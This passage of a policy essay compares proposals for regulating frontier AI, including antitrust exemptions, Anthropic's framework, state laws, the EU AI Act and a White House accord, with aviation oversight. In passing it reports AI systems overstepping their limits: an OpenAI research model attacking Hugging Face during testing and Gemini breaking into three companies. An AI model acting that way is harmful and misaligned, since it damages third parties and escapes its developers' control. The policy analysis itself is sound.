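The Senate bill tries to prevent abuse by requiring that companies act exclusively for safety, but this test may not work well. A slowdown almost always has commercial effects. If judges apply the test strictly, it will protect few slowdowns, and companies may stay as nervous as before. If they apply it loosely, it could protect a cartel with a plausible safety argument. The bill also lacks several obvious safeguards:

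- Companies need only notify the Justice Department of a delay and do not have to wait for approval.
- The notice stays secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn of the agreement.
- A delay has no automatic end date.
- The bill says explicitly that its protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing or boycotts, but it does not repeat this for delays.

An American exemption also would not protect the companies from the European Commission, which can punish agreements that affect customers in Europe.

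Opponents can also answer the argument about distillation by noting that the government could itself restrict access to the most capable models, as it did when it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable for 18 days. It could also require every developer to allow a 90-day review. Either measure would bind companies that refused to cooperate. Felstead, who favors more cooperation on safety, thinks a legal duty to stop at dangerous levels of capability would be the cleanest solution but is unlikely in the near term. Amodei himself proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement in his second essay, in November.

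The case for an exemption is good where companies need to exchange information quickly, because the benefit is clear and the companies can leave out prices and launch dates. It is much weaker for agreements to delay models. If Congress wants to allow such agreements before it can pass a general rule, it should at least require government approval, a public explanation and a short time limit.

Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could state, for example, that the government will not challenge a shared test method or a properly run incident database. Guidance could do little to protect an agreement to slow development, since the agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers*.

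Hanley and Rao propose temporary safety talks instead of an exemption, and existing law also suggests sensible limits for those talks. An independent chair could publish the agenda in advance, admit smaller developers and outside experts, and keep prices and release plans out of the discussion. The companies could compare failures and recommend tests, but each would then decide for itself whether to delay a model. Aviation's rulemaking committees work similarly.

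## Government safety rules that bind every AI developer

AI companies do not need an antitrust exemption to obey the same safety law, and none can win customers by skipping a precaution the law requires of them all. Amodei asked for such a law in June 2026, three months before he asked for permission to coordinate with other companies.

### Amodei's proposal for an aviation-style regulator

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI models with cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted the US government to regulate the most capable models roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft. These models would have to undergo technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Anthropic had previously supported transparency laws, which make companies publish their safety procedures and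 test results. Amodei wrote that these laws made sense when nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but were no longer enough now that models could find serious security flaws.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for legislators. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

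Within six months of the law passing, each company would also have to bring in an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk reports, then state in a published review whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. Amodei would accept either a government agency or licensed private organizations as evaluators.

Anthropic was less definite about who could stop a release. One option was an agency that could act in four situations:

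1. The company has not completed and published the required reports.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggested that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first and should not be able to act on its own opinion of the risk.

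Anthropic's framework is milder than the FAA's regulation. Boeing cannot deliver a new type of airliner until the FAA approves the design, but the framework does not require a certificate before each model release. The agency's power would be closer to the FAA's power to ground an airplane. The framework also focuses on deployed models. Companies would have to report on risky models they use internally, but an agency might have had no clear power to stop the kind of test in which OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face a month later.

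Other AI leaders wanted different regulators. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Demis Hassabis favored a body like FINRA, which the American securities industry funds and the federal government oversees. The new body would begin with voluntary reviews that might become compulsory. Altman preferred a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI had also proposed an outside evaluator, but without the power to block a release.

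### Sacks's "DMV for AI"

When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks did so in August, calling Amodei's strategy regulatory capture, in which companies get the government to write rules that serve their own interests. He also said a "DMV for AI" would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same constraints.

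Queues are a risk if every model has to wait for a government test. The FAA handled its workload partly by delegating checks to Boeing, and that delegation contributed to the failures in certifying the 737 MAX. But Sacks's objection applies less to Anthropic's framework, because it would let a developer release a model without waiting for a permit.

On China, Kahn replied that Chinese rules on labeling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. This is a weak answer because labeling content does little to slow model development. China's October proposal to restrict AI tools that find software flaws is better evidence that China will accept some limits, but the proposal does not show that China would match an American approval system.

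Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and favor smaller ones. The thresholds in its framework support that claim, since they would exempt a startup with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget, however much computing power it used. Kahn added that regulation need not destroy competition. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's joke that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, and noted that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

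Exempting small companies leaves a safety gap, because a developer can build a dangerous model before it earns much money. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup worth about $32 billion whose website has only around 320 words. A threshold based on revenue alone could miss such a company, which is a good reason for Anthropic's alternative test based on research spending.

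Sacks had also complained that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability. But under Anthropic's proposed framework, complying with federal rules would not by itself protect a company from lawsuits under other laws, so developers would still face liability after harm.

### The state laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and controlling catastrophic risks. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

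| Law | What each developer decides | What the largest developers must all do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Its danger thresholds, tests and safeguards | Publish a framework and follow it, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents within 15 days | A state emergency office receives the reports, and the attorney general can seek fines |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as in California | Publish a framework, register with the state, and report critical incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
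| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same as in California | Publish a framework and, from 2028, have an audit every year | Independent auditors |
| EU AI Act | How to test its models and reduce the risks | Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect models from theft | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand information and test models itself |

The state laws mostly require a company to follow its own plan. California requires a developer to explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous, but sets no threshold itself. A developer can also weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California would therefore allow a change like the one Anthropic made in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. The laws make a race to the bottom easier to see and punish a company that secretly ignores its plan, but they set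 no minimum for how strict the plan must be.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The EU law goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks as well as describe them. A company does not need approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to its models. The Act also applies to Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. Releasing a model's weights for free does not exempt a developer from the duties for systemic risk.

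The penalties differ even more than the duties. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, according to Kahn, so a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which at that rate would be almost $2 billion.

Incident-reporting laws may also miss useful warnings. California requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. But the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and Google felt it did not have to disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies. The NTSB, by contrast, investigated the door plug accident thoroughly even though it caused only minor injuries.

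### Voluntary reviews and bills in Congress

The federal government reviews some models before release, but companies can refuse. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary reviews in June, after postponing an earlier ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

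Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require companies to give the federal government access to the most advanced models. But according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the government could only offer guidance. It could not block a release or make a company fix the problems it found.

The safety framework requirements in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft, closely follow the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill would add audits by federally licensed organizations and penalties of $1 million per violation (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Critics in the industry called the auditing "aggressive".

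The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. One national rule would be simpler to follow than several state rules, but if the federal rule were weak, preemption would remove stronger state protections. Anthropic therefore wants Congress to override state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own framework.

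In July, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, two of the draft's sponsors, followed it with the FRONTIER Act. The text from Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk to include models that evade their developer's control. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill would shorten the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, and that three of its four definitions of a critical incident do not require any harm. That would make it more useful than California's law for learning from near misses. Congress has not passed any of these bills.

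### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 29 accepts the principle behind the comparison with Boeing. It says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI business signed it. Each company promised to:

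- monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outsider check them too
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, but they did not promise one another to slow down.

Because the accord covers training, it addresses the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack more directly than a rule about releases would. But it is voluntary, and it initially had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to a timetable, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

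| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a schedule for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are also internal, so two companies could meet the January deadline with very different levels of protection. Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in the answer, rightly asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether the AI auditors remain independent of the industry.

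*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks said the accord showed the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". Both descriptions are fair, because the companies accepted responsibility in writing but face no stated penalty for breaking the accord, and companies that never signed it have no duties under it. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

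### What aviation has and AI lacks

Aviation regulators can compare a design with detailed technical requirements, but there is no agreed standard for showing that a highly capable AI model is safe enough. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's proposed testing system would need, including definitions of danger thresholds and institutions to do the assessments, did not exist yet. Illinois's auditors may therefore mostly check whether a company followed its own framework. The chemical industry's auditors similarly certified management practices, and the results were disappointing.

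AI also has no independent accident investigator like the NTSB. OpenAI investigated its own models' attack on Hugging Face. It shared a good deal of information and let in outside researchers, but it could choose the researchers and limit their visit. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a voluntary reporting system modeled on aviation's, according to his office (2026). Such a system would help companies learn from near misses, but voluntary reports cannot replace an investigator with the power to demand records and interview staff.

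The US government has shown that it can force a model offline, though only by improvising. In June it suddenly used export controls intended for national security to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) says the government did not disclose its concern at the time and later described it as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. The government and Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days before the controls ended.

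By contrast, the FAA published both the fault and the remedy when it grounded the 737-9s. A developer needs the same kind of information to fix a model, and competitors need it to check their own. The EU has a clearer legal power to withdraw a model, but only from its own market.

Countries also have no general system for recognizing one another's AI tests. The FAA and its European counterpart can rely on much of each other's work when they approve an aircraft. However, PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that the European Commission had to reach a separate agreement with Anthropic to get access to Mythos. According to Kahn, the June restrictions prompted Britain to study how losing access to American models would affect its economy.

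An American rule can bind a foreign company that sells in the United States, but it has less effect on a model trained in China and downloaded elsewhere. Recognizing each other's tests would not solve this problem unless countries also agreed on what the tests should require. Such an agreement with China looks unlikely. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump turned down the idea in October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

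### Capture, delay and scarce expertise

The danger of regulatory capture is greatest when companies help write rules that outsiders cannot read. In August the leading AI companies met officials at the White House to discuss how the government would review their models. The government kept its rulebook private, and smaller developers objected (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Aviation's rules, by contrast, are public. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organizations asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it and the public could hold officials to account. Some test questions must stay secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them, but that does not justify hiding who must take the tests and what happens if a model fails.

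Regulatory capture is not a good argument for leaving safety to the companies, because they have even more control over voluntary rules. Anthropic's framework includes some sensible protections. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common industry fund could pay them, so no evaluator would depend on the company it was judging.

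Delay is harder to avoid. The FAA's rule on aircraft doors took 15 years, while Moonshot's models became much better at hacking in about three months. A law that names particular tests could be out of date before it takes effect. Congress could instead set the duties and let an agency update the tests, as Anthropic suggests. This would give the agency more discretion, so it would need to explain its changes, and companies would need to be able to challenge them in court.

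Too few people know how to do the testing. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. If the law suddenly required every developer to hire an evaluator, several developers might depend on the same one and be exposed to its mistakes, as Google and Anthropic were with Irregular. Government funding could help new evaluators start, and officials could build their own testing teams, but they would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

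The shortage matters less for rules that are easy to verify. An inspector can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, whether anyone is watching the logs, and whether the company reported its last breach. Ordinary security specialists could do much of this work now. Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release is much harder, and a regulator that issued certificates before it could judge this might give the public false confidence.
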